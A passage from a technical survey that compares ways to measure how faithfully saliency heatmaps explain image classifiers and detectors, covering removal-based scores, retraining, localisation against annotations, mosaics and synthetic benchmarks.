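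Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them from universities, to choose between conflicting explanations of a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. When explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. In their summary, Krishna and colleagues write that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, but that figure is based on only 14 people who said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, and five had no answer. The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was.

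## Scoring a heatmap by removing what it marks

The most common way to measure faithfulness is to remove the regions that a heatmap marks as important and record how far the detector's score falls. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly. The test needs no annotated images.

### Deletion and insertion

The oldest version, pixel flipping, comes from a 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) recount in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. It switched the pixels of a two-tone image to the opposite tone, most important first. Pixels in a colour photograph have no opposite, so later versions use replacement content such as black, grey or noise. The score that Petsiuk and colleagues call **deletion** works as follows:

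1. Rank the pixels by their value in the heatmap.
2. Replace them in steps, most important first, and run the detector after each step.
3. Plot the detector's score against the share of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

Let *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ be the image after *k* of *L* steps. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compute the area as a plain mean:

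Deletion = (1/*L*) Σₖ *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾)

A low value is good. **Insertion** starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels, most important first. The formula is the same, with *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ as the image after *k* restorations, but here a high value is good. Tomsett and colleagues use the area *over* the deletion curve (AOPC), for which a high value is also good:

AOPC = 1/(*L* + 1) × ⟨ Σₖ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

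The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. An object detector returns boxes instead of a single class score, so *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) tracks how closely the output for the altered image resembles the original detection.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the importance values, as Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. On the three-region detector, RISE gave A, B and C the values 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75, while Sobol gave them 0.58, 0.58 and 0.13. The RISE heatmap would look almost uniform, while the Sobol heatmap would show C as much less important than A and B, yet both get the same score.

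The next table gives the results for three orders. The areas come from joining the points with straight lines.

| Order, most important first | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (low is good) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.63 |
| C, A, B (occlusion, plain gradient) | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.57 |
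| A, C, B (none of the methods) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |

The Shapley order, A, B, C, has the better deletion area. It also has the better plain mean, 0.43 against 0.50. But after one removal the occlusion order looks better, because its score is 0.7, against 0.9 for the Shapley order. After two removals, the areas up to that point are equal, at 0.75. The winner therefore depends on when removal stops, and studies stop at different points. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels, while Tomsett and colleagues remove up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in their small images. Gevaert and colleagues also propose removing regions until the detector's verdict changes and counting the removals. If the three-region detector classifies a face as fake when the score is above 0.5, the Shapley order needs two removals and the occlusion order three.

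The order A, C, B has the best insertion score of the three and the worst deletion score. Once A is visible, adding B doesn't raise the detector's score, so restoring C next gives a better insertion score. Removing A and B together gives a better deletion score, because either one alone keeps the detector's score high. When the evidence is redundant, different heatmaps score best on insertion and deletion.

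Insertion and deletion scores also conflict on real images. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 0.50 against 0.27 for integrated gradients, but integrated gradients did better on deletion, with 0.029 against 0.044. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such reversals to the sharpness of the heatmap. A sharp heatmap does well on deletion, while a spread-out one like RISE's does well on insertion because it also brings in secondary evidence.

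### Removing whole segments

Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing one of them changes little. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, therefore remove whole segments. They divide the image with SLIC, rank the segments by the average importance of their pixels, and replace them one after another with the average colour of the dataset. They divide each score by the original score, so that images with different starting scores become comparable, and take the area over the curve (AOC):

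IROF = (1/*N*) Σₙ AOC[ *f*(*x*ₙ⁽ˡ⁾) / *f*(*x*ₙ) ]

Here *N* is the number of images and *l* runs from zero to the number of segments. Higher values are better. On the three-region detector, the Shapley order scores 0.37 and the occlusion order scores 0.30.

Rieger and Hansen used forty images to test whether their score can distinguish the plain gradient's heatmaps from a random order of removal. With average-colour filling, the p-value was 0.0000036 for segments and 0.042 for single pixels, a much clearer result for segments. With black filling, the p-values were 0.12 for segments and 0.062 for single pixels, so the choice of filling mattered at least as much as the choice between segments and pixels. The caption to these results gives all four p-values as below 0.05, which is wrong for the two with black filling.

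They also scored seven kinds of heatmap on a network that classifies skin lesions into seven diseases:

| Heatmap | IROF score |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 35.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 35.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 33.0 |
| Sobel edge filter | 30.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 29.2 |
| Plain gradient | 25.7 |
| LIME | 23.2 |
| Random order | 19.2 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that blocks negative values on the way back through the network. The Sobel filter marks edges in the picture without using the network, yet it beat LIME, the plain gradient and integrated gradients. A heatmap can therefore do fairly well on a removal score without containing any information about the detector, so beating a random order is too weak a test. LIME did worse than the filter even though the score is based on segments, which LIME also uses. Rieger and Hansen attribute LIME's uneven results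 on other networks to its random sampling. They also caution that they trained the skin-lesion network on a small dataset.

### Images unlike the training data

When removing a region lowers the score, the region may have contained evidence, or the altered image may be so unlike the training images that the score has become meaningless. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the second effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

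None of the fillings avoids the problem entirely. Gevaert and colleagues note that average colour hardly changes a pixel already close to it, that noise and flat colour both add sharp detail that natural images lack, and that blur may leave some of the evidence in place. The filling can also change which heatmaps do well, as it did for Kuturin and colleagues. *A matter of attitude* (2023) found that heatmaps built from positive gradients did better than the standard version when removed pixels turned black, as did heatmaps built from negative gradients when they turned white. This makes sense, because a positive gradient means that darkening the pixel lowers the score.

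Researchers disagree about whether deletion or insertion is the more reliable score. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and its first steps stay close to that image, while insertion starts from a black one. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) calls deletion uninformative in most cases. In its ImageNet test, a random heatmap scored 0.13 on deletion, hardly worse than Gradient × Input at 0.10 or SmoothGrad at 0.08. Each paper introduces its own explanation method and prefers the score on which that method ranks first, so neither preference is strong evidence.

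### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues reply to the out-of-distribution problem by retraining. A grey pixel counts as uninformative, they argue, only for a network that has learned to treat it so. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the most important 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
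3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, five times for each percentage.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmaps.

The ROAR experiments tested 18 variants of gradient methods on three collections of photographs (general objects, birds and food), which required 540 altered datasets. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, on all three collections and at every percentage of pixels removed. SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two of its variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Squaring without the noisy copies gave only a slight advantage over random. In 2024, however, Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain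 in faithfulness from such variants. The ROAR experiments did not include LIME or Grad-CAM.

ROAR is slow. Rieger and Hansen estimated that it would take 241 days on eight graphics processors for the methods they wanted to compare, because each method requires 25 training runs of 29 hours. ROAR also gives one score for a method as a whole, so it cannot show whether a particular heatmap is faithful.

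The more serious objection is that a retrained network is a different model. Suppose two eyes in a forged face carry the same trace and a detector uses only the left one. A faithful heatmap marks the left eye. When that eye is removed, the new network learns to use the right eye, its accuracy stays high, and the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason, saying that it tests which pixels are informative in the data, not which ones the model used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ. They reply that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network too, and that testing several removal percentages should reveal redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy. But the heatmap of the left eye would still score badly, because accuracy drops only after the right eye is removed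 too.

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration of ROAR has the same ambiguity. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and ranked the other twelve as most important. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as those twelve were removed. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone, which they take as proof that ROAR detects a bad ranking. But in their formula all 16 features share a random disturbance. A linear model can use the twelve to estimate that disturbance and subtract it from the other four, so the twelve were useful to the original model. The test without retraining arguably reflected this use correctly, while ROAR correctly showed that the twelve carried no information about the label.

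### Filling that leaves no outline

Retraining creates another problem, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analyse in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a grey patch there. The retrained network can identify the side from the patch's position, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

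They express this leak with mutual information, written I(*a*; *b*), which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let *y* be the correct class, *m* the mask of removed pixels and *x*′ the image after filling. Then

I(*x*′; *y*) = I(*x*′; *y* | *m*) + I(*m*; *y*) − I(*m*; *y* | *x*′)

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the filled image. If the filling is a flat colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and the whole second term distorts the result.

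The distortion can be large. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, and it reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the same kind of network trained on the full images. This may explain part of the ROAR result, since the shape of a random mask gives no information about the class, while a mask from a gradient method may trace the object and so keep the retrained network's accuracy high.

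An alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the mask hard to detect. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct ones and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours have also been removed, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. ROAD adds a little noise to keep a network from learning to recognise the averages, then scores the altered images with the original network.

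Rong and colleagues judged the change by how closely different versions of the test agreed when ranking eight methods. These were integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each used alone and with each of three noise-averaging schemes. They removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. In the second order, accuracy stays high for longer if the heatmap is good.

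| Rank correlation between | Average-colour filling | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained and not retrained, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and not retrained, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With average-colour filling and retraining, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients was the worst of its family in one removal order and the best in the other. With the new filling, it was the best in both. Retraining now made little difference, so Rong and colleagues dropped it, which cut the time to score one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

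The two tests agree more closely, but they could share an error, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking is correct. Correlations of about 0.6 also leave considerable disagreement. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of it may be legitimate, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. Their findings may not apply to LIME and Grad-CAM, which they didn't test. They removed pixels at random to check that the filling was hard to detect, and scattered pixels have intact neighbours nearby. Grad-CAM and LIME mark large connected areas, and filling one by averaging inward from its edge produces a smooth patch that a network might easily detect.

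### How rankings vary from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where researchers check whether different raters agree before they trust a rating. Each image served as a rater that ranks the explanation methods. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

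The experiment used one convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and all 10,000 test images. It compared the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), with a Sobel edge filter for comparison. The highest α was 0.48, for removing the 100 most important pixels and filling with the average colour. It was that high partly because the edge filter ranked low on most images. Without the filter, α was 0.37, and with random colours as filling it was 0.13. The averages over 10,000 images were precise enough to rank the methods for the dataset as a whole, but that ranking was a poor guide to which heatmap would score best on any one image.

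The dataset-wide ranking also depended on details. With the most important pixels removed first, Gradient × Input won when the filling was the average colour, and DeepSHAP won when it was random colours. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, the ranking reversed. The edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition came out on top and Gradient × Input came last. They offer two explanations:

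- The edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition give low importance to large areas of even colour, and greying those areas first costs the network little.
- Gradient × Input and DeepSHAP give some pixels negative values, so removal starts with the pixels that supposedly count against the class. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left its score almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random.

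Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network, so they claim only that removal scores can be unreliable. Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to eight datasets and 14 methods, including LIME and Grad-CAM. Most scores again ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image, and insertion was among the least consistent. The choice of filling affected deletion scores less than in the earlier study. On ImageNet, deletion scores with average-colour filling had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those for blur and 0.85 with those for random noise. For insertion, the correlation between average colour and noise was only 0.54. Different scores correlated weakly with each other, and Klein and colleagues later found similar disagreement among their 20 scores. For face forgeries, Gowrisankar and Thing replaced removal with faint, targeted noise.

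Because averages hide so much variation, Gevaert and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of images on which one method beats another. They compared DeepSHAP, which averages over several reference images, with DeepLIFT, which uses only one and needs less computation. Their average scores were very similar. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images by most scores, but on a set of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every score.

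## Scoring a heatmap against a known location

Localisation scores compare the heatmap with a region that people consider relevant, such as a radiologist's outline of a tumour. They don't alter the image, so they avoid most of the trouble with removal scores. They need annotated images but very little computing time.

### Three measures of the match

Let *G* be the set of pixels in the annotated region and *h*(*p*) the heatmap's value at pixel *p*, with negative values set to zero. Three scores are common:

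- **The pointing game** counts a hit if the hottest pixel lies in *G*. The share of hits is also called the hit rate.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** measures overlap. It keeps only the pixels whose value reaches a cut-off τ. If *A* is the set of those pixels, IoU(τ) = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*A* ∪ *G*|. Identical regions score 1, and regions with no pixel in common score 0.
- **The share of importance inside** is the sum of *h*(*p*) over *G*, divided by the sum over the whole image.

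These scores can rank the same two heatmaps differently. Suppose an image has 16 cells, four of them annotated. A sharp heatmap gives 1.0 to one annotated cell and 0 to the rest. A broad heatmap gives 0.9 to all four annotated cells, 1.0 to one cell outside them and 0.4 to three others.

| Score | Sharp heatmap | Broad heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
| IoU, cut-off 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
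| IoU, cut-off 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| IoU, cut-off 0.95 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of importance inside | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The sharp heatmap scores higher on the pointing game and on the share inside, but the broad one scores higher on overlap unless the cut-off is very high. These measures can also conflict on real images. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows an X-ray on which a heatmap for fluid around the lung has an IoU of only 0.078 with the radiologists' outline but still counts as a hit in the pointing game.

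### Agreement with the annotator

As the wolf and husky experiment showed, a detector may use something outside the annotated region. Running every method on the same detector doesn't remove this problem. If a detector recognises a collapsed lung by the drain inserted to treat it, a method that marks the lung outscores one that faithfully marks the drain. Localisation scores therefore rank methods by faithfulness only if the detector relies on the annotated region, and users often want a heatmap in order to find out whether it does.

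Researchers can check whether a heatmap's score depends on the detector. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) measured how well heatmaps overlap with boxes drawn around pneumonia, and how that overlap changes when the network's weights are randomised. If a heatmap overlaps just as well after randomisation, its score comes from the picture or from where the disease usually appears. The check can catch a heatmap like the central blob that Kuturin and colleagues tested, but passing it does not show that a heatmap is faithful.

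### Chest X-rays

Saporta and colleagues compared seven explanation methods with human experts. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which provided a human score for comparison. The detectors used three convolutional architectures, and each detector was an ensemble of 30 networks. The team ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on all three architectures. They ran occlusion, LRP, DeepLIFT and Eigen-CAM on only one, DenseNet121, and did not test LIME.

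Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally localised best, but it did worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was about a quarter lower and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76% lower. Grad-CAM generally trailed the radiologists most on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on one X-ray. There were exceptions, such as consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), where its overlap was 56% higher than theirs. It did not significantly beat them on hit rate for any finding.

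These figures cover only X-rays on which the detector correctly reported the finding, so missed diagnoses did not lower the heatmaps' scores. But a detector can reach a correct diagnosis from the wrong evidence. The detector recognised support devices such as tubes very well, with an AUROC of 0.969. (AUROC is the probability that an image with the finding gets a higher score than one without it.) Yet Grad-CAM's hottest pixel fell on the device in only 36% of cases, and the average IoU was 0.16. The detector may have relied on something that tends to accompany the devices, or Grad-CAM's cells may be too large to trace a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method is at fault.

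Two of their other results suggest that the model is at least partly responsible. Grad-CAM localised better when the detector was more confident. For all ten findings, it also had better overlap on the 30-network ensemble than on the best single network, although this may be because combining many networks smooths out errors in the heatmaps.

Arun and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, report a similar shortfall against a different standard. They compared eight explanation methods with networks trained specifically to locate abnormalities, using one dataset for segmentation (outlining) and one for detection. All eight performed worse than the localisation networks and failed at least one of the study's criteria. Most were also less repeatable and reproducible than those networks. Five methods on the segmentation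 dataset and two on the detection dataset also failed a test of whether heatmaps respond to changes in the model's weights.

Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation model whenever the goal is to locate the disease. That advice is sound, but the comparison is little evidence of how faithful the heatmaps are, because the localisation networks learned to match annotated locations, while the heatmaps explain classifiers, which have a different task.

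*MedicalPatchNet* uses the X-ray annotations from Saporta and colleagues to report hit rates on the same ten findings for a network designed to produce patch-by-patch explanations. The network classifies those findings about as well as a conventional one, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908. But the two networks are different detectors, so comparing their hit rates doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method.

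### The cut-off that turns a heatmap into a region

Overlap scores need a cut-off, and the choice can change the ranking of methods. Saporta and colleagues used an algorithm that sets the cut-off separately for each finding. They got similar results when they instead chose the cut-offs that gave the best overlap on a separate set of images. Using a single fixed cut-off for every method is riskier, as *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) shows with photographs of skin lesions.

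Aksoy trained ResNet-18 to distinguish melanoma from other lesions. It classified 91.75% of the test images correctly but missed 40% of the melanomas. Aksoy then ran seven methods on 500 test images, scaled each heatmap to values between 0 and 1, and measured its overlap with the outline of the lesion. Three of the methods are variants of integrated gradients (IG).

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the IoU curve |
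|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur IG | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided IG | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Plain IG | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME is fourth at a cut-off of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad IG also change places. Aksoy's remedy is to compute the overlap at 19 evenly spaced cut-offs and take the area under the resulting curve:

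AUC-IoU = ∫ IoU(τ) dτ, from τ = 0.05 to τ = 0.95

By this measure, XRAI ranks first, LIME second, SmoothGrad IG third, Grad-CAM fourth and plain integrated gradients last. The difference between SmoothGrad IG and Grad-CAM is not statistically significant.

The paper also claims that the choice of cut-off can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points, but its own table doesn't support this. The figure comes from plain integrated gradients, whose area is 32.9% below its IoU at 0.3 and 202.7% above its IoU at 0.7, a difference of 235.6 points. Its IoU fell only 7 percentage points, from 0.090 to 0.020, and the method ranked last at all three cut-offs. The 202.7% is so large because the calculation divides by an IoU close to zero. The evidence that rankings change is LIME's move from fourth to first.

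Even LIME's rise in the ranking needs a closer look, because its overlap doesn't change at all as the cut-off rises. Aksoy attributes this to superpixels, but LIME normally gives superpixels different coefficients, so a higher cut-off should remove some of them. A constant overlap suggests that the heatmap had only two values, marked and unmarked. In that case, the software had already selected the superpixels before the cut-off was applied, and LIME rose only because the other heatmaps shrank. LIME's area under the curve supports this reading, since it is exactly 10% below its IoU, as expected for a constant curve over a range of cut-offs 0.9 wide.

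The area under the curve depends less on a single cut-off, but it still depends on how the heatmap's values are scaled. Taking the square root of every value keeps the pixels in the same order but raises the middling values, so more pixels pass each cut-off and the area changes. Another remedy, closer to what Saporta and colleagues did, is to use the best cut-off for each method. Ranked by the highest of the three IoU values in the table, LIME comes fourth, behind XRAI, SmoothGrad IG and Grad-CAM. Both remedies give the same first and last place, but they differ on whether LIME beats Grad-CAM.

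### Detectors that draw boxes

Most explanation methods need a single number *f*(*x*) to explain, but an object detector such as YOLO returns a list of boxes. When a perturbation method hides part of the image, the detector may return more boxes, fewer boxes or slightly shifted boxes, so there is no fixed output to track.

D-RISE, the method introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapts RISE to object detectors. For each masked image, it finds the box that best matches the original detection, based on how much the two boxes overlap and how similar their class scores are. This match score replaces *f*(*x*) in RISE's weighted sum of masks. The result is a heatmap for the original detection, and the method still needs only the detector's output.

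Grad-CAM has a different problem because it gives each feature map a single weight. If a photograph contains two dogs and the user wants an explanation for the box around one of them, a feature map that responds to dogs gets a high weight and the heatmap highlights both.

Localisation scores are also harder to interpret for detectors. A heatmap that coloured in the predicted box would match the annotated box almost perfectly whenever the detector was right, without showing which pixels led to the detection. A faithful heatmap might score lower because it included the road under a car, if the detector had used the road to find the car.

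### Mosaics

One way to reduce the dependence on annotators is to construct images in which the relevant part is known. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, put four photographs together in a 2×2 mosaic. Two show the target class, such as cats, and the other two show different classes. The explanation method has to explain the score for the target class. The Focus score is the share of importance inside the two target photographs:

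Focus = (importance in the two target photographs) / (importance in the whole mosaic)

The score counts only positive importance. Since the target photographs fill half the mosaic and their positions are random, a heatmap that ignores the requested class, such as a blob in the middle or the output of an edge filter, scores 0.5 on average. Each photograph keeps its original pixels and size, so only the borders between photographs look unlike the network's training images.

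Arias-Duart and colleagues tested six methods on three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18), each in four versions for different sets of images. They ran LIME on only two of the sets because it requires so much computation. The table gives the range of average scores across the networks.

| Method | Dogs and cats | Museum artworks | Indoor scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
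| Grad-CAM | 0.91–0.97 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.79–0.88 |
| LRP | 0.92–0.97 | 0.72–0.89 | 0.60–0.92 | 0.73–0.88 |
| LIME | 0.89–0.97 | 0.67–0.80 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.70–0.76 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50–0.51 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.53–0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.50–0.57 | 0.52–0.58 |

Grad-CAM had the highest average in eight of the twelve experiments, LRP in three and LIME in one. LIME was always among the top three, but its scores on the artworks varied more between mosaics than any other method's. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored so low that Arias-Duart and colleagues called the two methods' explanations almost random with respect to the model.

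That verdict may be too harsh on integrated gradients, because the score discards negative values. Suppose the target photographs receive +5 and −3 in total and the other two receive +4 and −4. The Focus score is 5/9, or 0.56, which is close to chance. But the net importance is +2 for the target photographs and 0 for the others, so the sums favor the correct half of the mosaic. A noisy pixel-level heatmap can behave like this, while Grad-CAM removes negative values only after adding up the feature maps, so they can first offset positive ones. Even so, the integrated gradients heatmap is still hard to read as a picture, because a user sees marks everywhere.

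Mosaics don't fully separate the method's errors from the model's either. In one mosaic, Grad-CAM's explanation for "peacock" fell partly on an iguana's head, on a round scale that resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers. Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that the low score came from the network confusing the two patterns, not from a mistake by Grad-CAM, and they propose using such cases to find biases in models. Because the network's confusions can lower the score, scores tend to rise with the network's accuracy. A check with randomised weights shows that the score depends on what the network has learned. Grad-CAM scored 0.94 on VGG16 trained on dogs and cats, and 0.49 when the weights were random.

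Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, repeated the test on ImageNet mosaics with two other networks and two more methods, including Kernel SHAP. LIME had the best average on ResNet50 but the fifth-best on VGG11, where Grad-CAM came first. The ranking was fairly consistent across mosaics, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.71 on ResNet50 and 0.56 on VGG11, compared with at most 0.48 for the removal scores that Tomsett and colleagues tested. α dropped to 0.25 and 0.14 when the mosaics combined two similar breeds of mountain dog, which the networks could hardly tell apart.

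Fresz and colleagues also point out that a method that marked a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score while being useless as an explanation. They added scores that count negative importance, such as the share of all importance, positive and negative, that has the correct sign for its photograph. No method did well on all of them. Integrated gradients stayed near 0.5 on most, but these scores also add up absolute amounts, so noise of opposite signs still does not cancel out. Fresz and colleagues also describe a stricter test by Rao and colleagues, in which each part of the model's output can use only one photograph of the mosaic.

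### Synthetic images

Mosaics show which photograph should matter but not which pixels. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, went further and generated images of simple shapes on textured backgrounds. They calculated the correct output for each image from its shapes, so they knew how important each shape was. They made three sets of images: one with the same striped background throughout, one with the same wood texture throughout, and one with backgrounds drawn from 5,640 textures. They trained a separate convolutional network on each set, and all three made nearly perfect predictions, so it is likely, but not certain, that the networks used the shapes as intended.

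Two scores compare each heatmap with the known importance values, treating both as distributions over the image. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, so a perfect match scores 0. The similarity score adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so a perfect match scores 1. The similarity score is more sensitive than the earth mover's distance to faint noise spread over the background.

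The table shows six of the thirteen methods on the set with varied backgrounds.

| Method | Earth mover's distance (low is good) | Similarity (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.019 | 0.245 |
| LRP | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.039 |
| LIME | 0.394 | 0.015 |

Across the three sets and both scores, integrated gradients ranked third or fourth, Grad-CAM second to eighth, and LIME eleventh to thirteenth. Even the best similarity, 0.245, is far from 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the methods that pass the output back to the pixels, except SmoothGrad, are the most faithful. They didn't test a heatmap that ignores the network, such as an edge filter, so it's unclear how much of guided backpropagation's success comes from the network.

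They attribute the poor results of the perturbation methods to out-of-distribution inputs. They suggest that with varied backgrounds the network learned to ignore the background, so hiding parts of it did less harm. RISE's results fit this explanation, since its distance fell from 0.823 with the wood texture to 0.302 with varied backgrounds. LIME's distance stayed at about 0.39, which the explanation doesn't account for. Every method ran with its default settings, and LIME's superpixels may have followed the texture instead of the shapes. RISE is at a further disadvantage under these scores because it gives even irrelevant areas a value well above zero, which spreads its distribution over the whole image.

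### Large targets and small ones

The mosaics and the synthetic images give almost opposite rankings. Integrated gradients was near the bottom on mosaics and near the top on synthetic images, while LIME did the reverse. Target size probably explains some of this, since a heatmap made of large cells or superpixels can match half a mosaic much more easily than the exact pixels of a shape. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame Grad-CAM's results on misalignment introduced when its small heatmap is enlarged to the size of the image.

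Aksoy's results by lesion size support this explanation, because the detector, the methods and the score were the same for small and large lesions. The small lesions cover at most 7% of the photograph, and the large ones at least 14%.

| Method | Small lesions | Large lesions |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.106 | 0.254 |
| Blur IG | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.083 | 0.149 |
| Guided IG | 0.070 | 0.121 |
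| LIME | 0.061 | 0.194 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 0.171 |
| Plain IG | 0.031 | 0.087 |

All three variants of integrated gradients beat LIME and Grad-CAM on small lesions but lost to both on large ones. Grad-CAM moved from sixth place to third. Aksoy took its heatmap from a layer before the last group of convolutional layers, so its cells were smaller than usual. The larger cells of the last convolutional layer, the usual choice, would probably have made small lesions even harder to match.

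Plain integrated gradients ranked last at both sizes, so size isn't the whole explanation. A lesion outline is a filled area, and a heatmap of scattered pixels covers little of it even if every pixel lies inside. XRAI uses the same kind of gradients but sums them over segments and adds a white baseline to the black one. Its area under the IoU curve is three times that of plain integrated gradients.

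## Testing whether a heatmap depends on what the model learned

An edge filter can do fairly well on a removal score, and a blob in the middle of the picture can do well on localisation, although neither uses the detector. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed checking for this problem directly by destroying what the network has learned and seeing whether the heatmap changes.

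### The randomisation test

The test works as follows:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue towards the input, one layer or block at a time, until all the weights are random.
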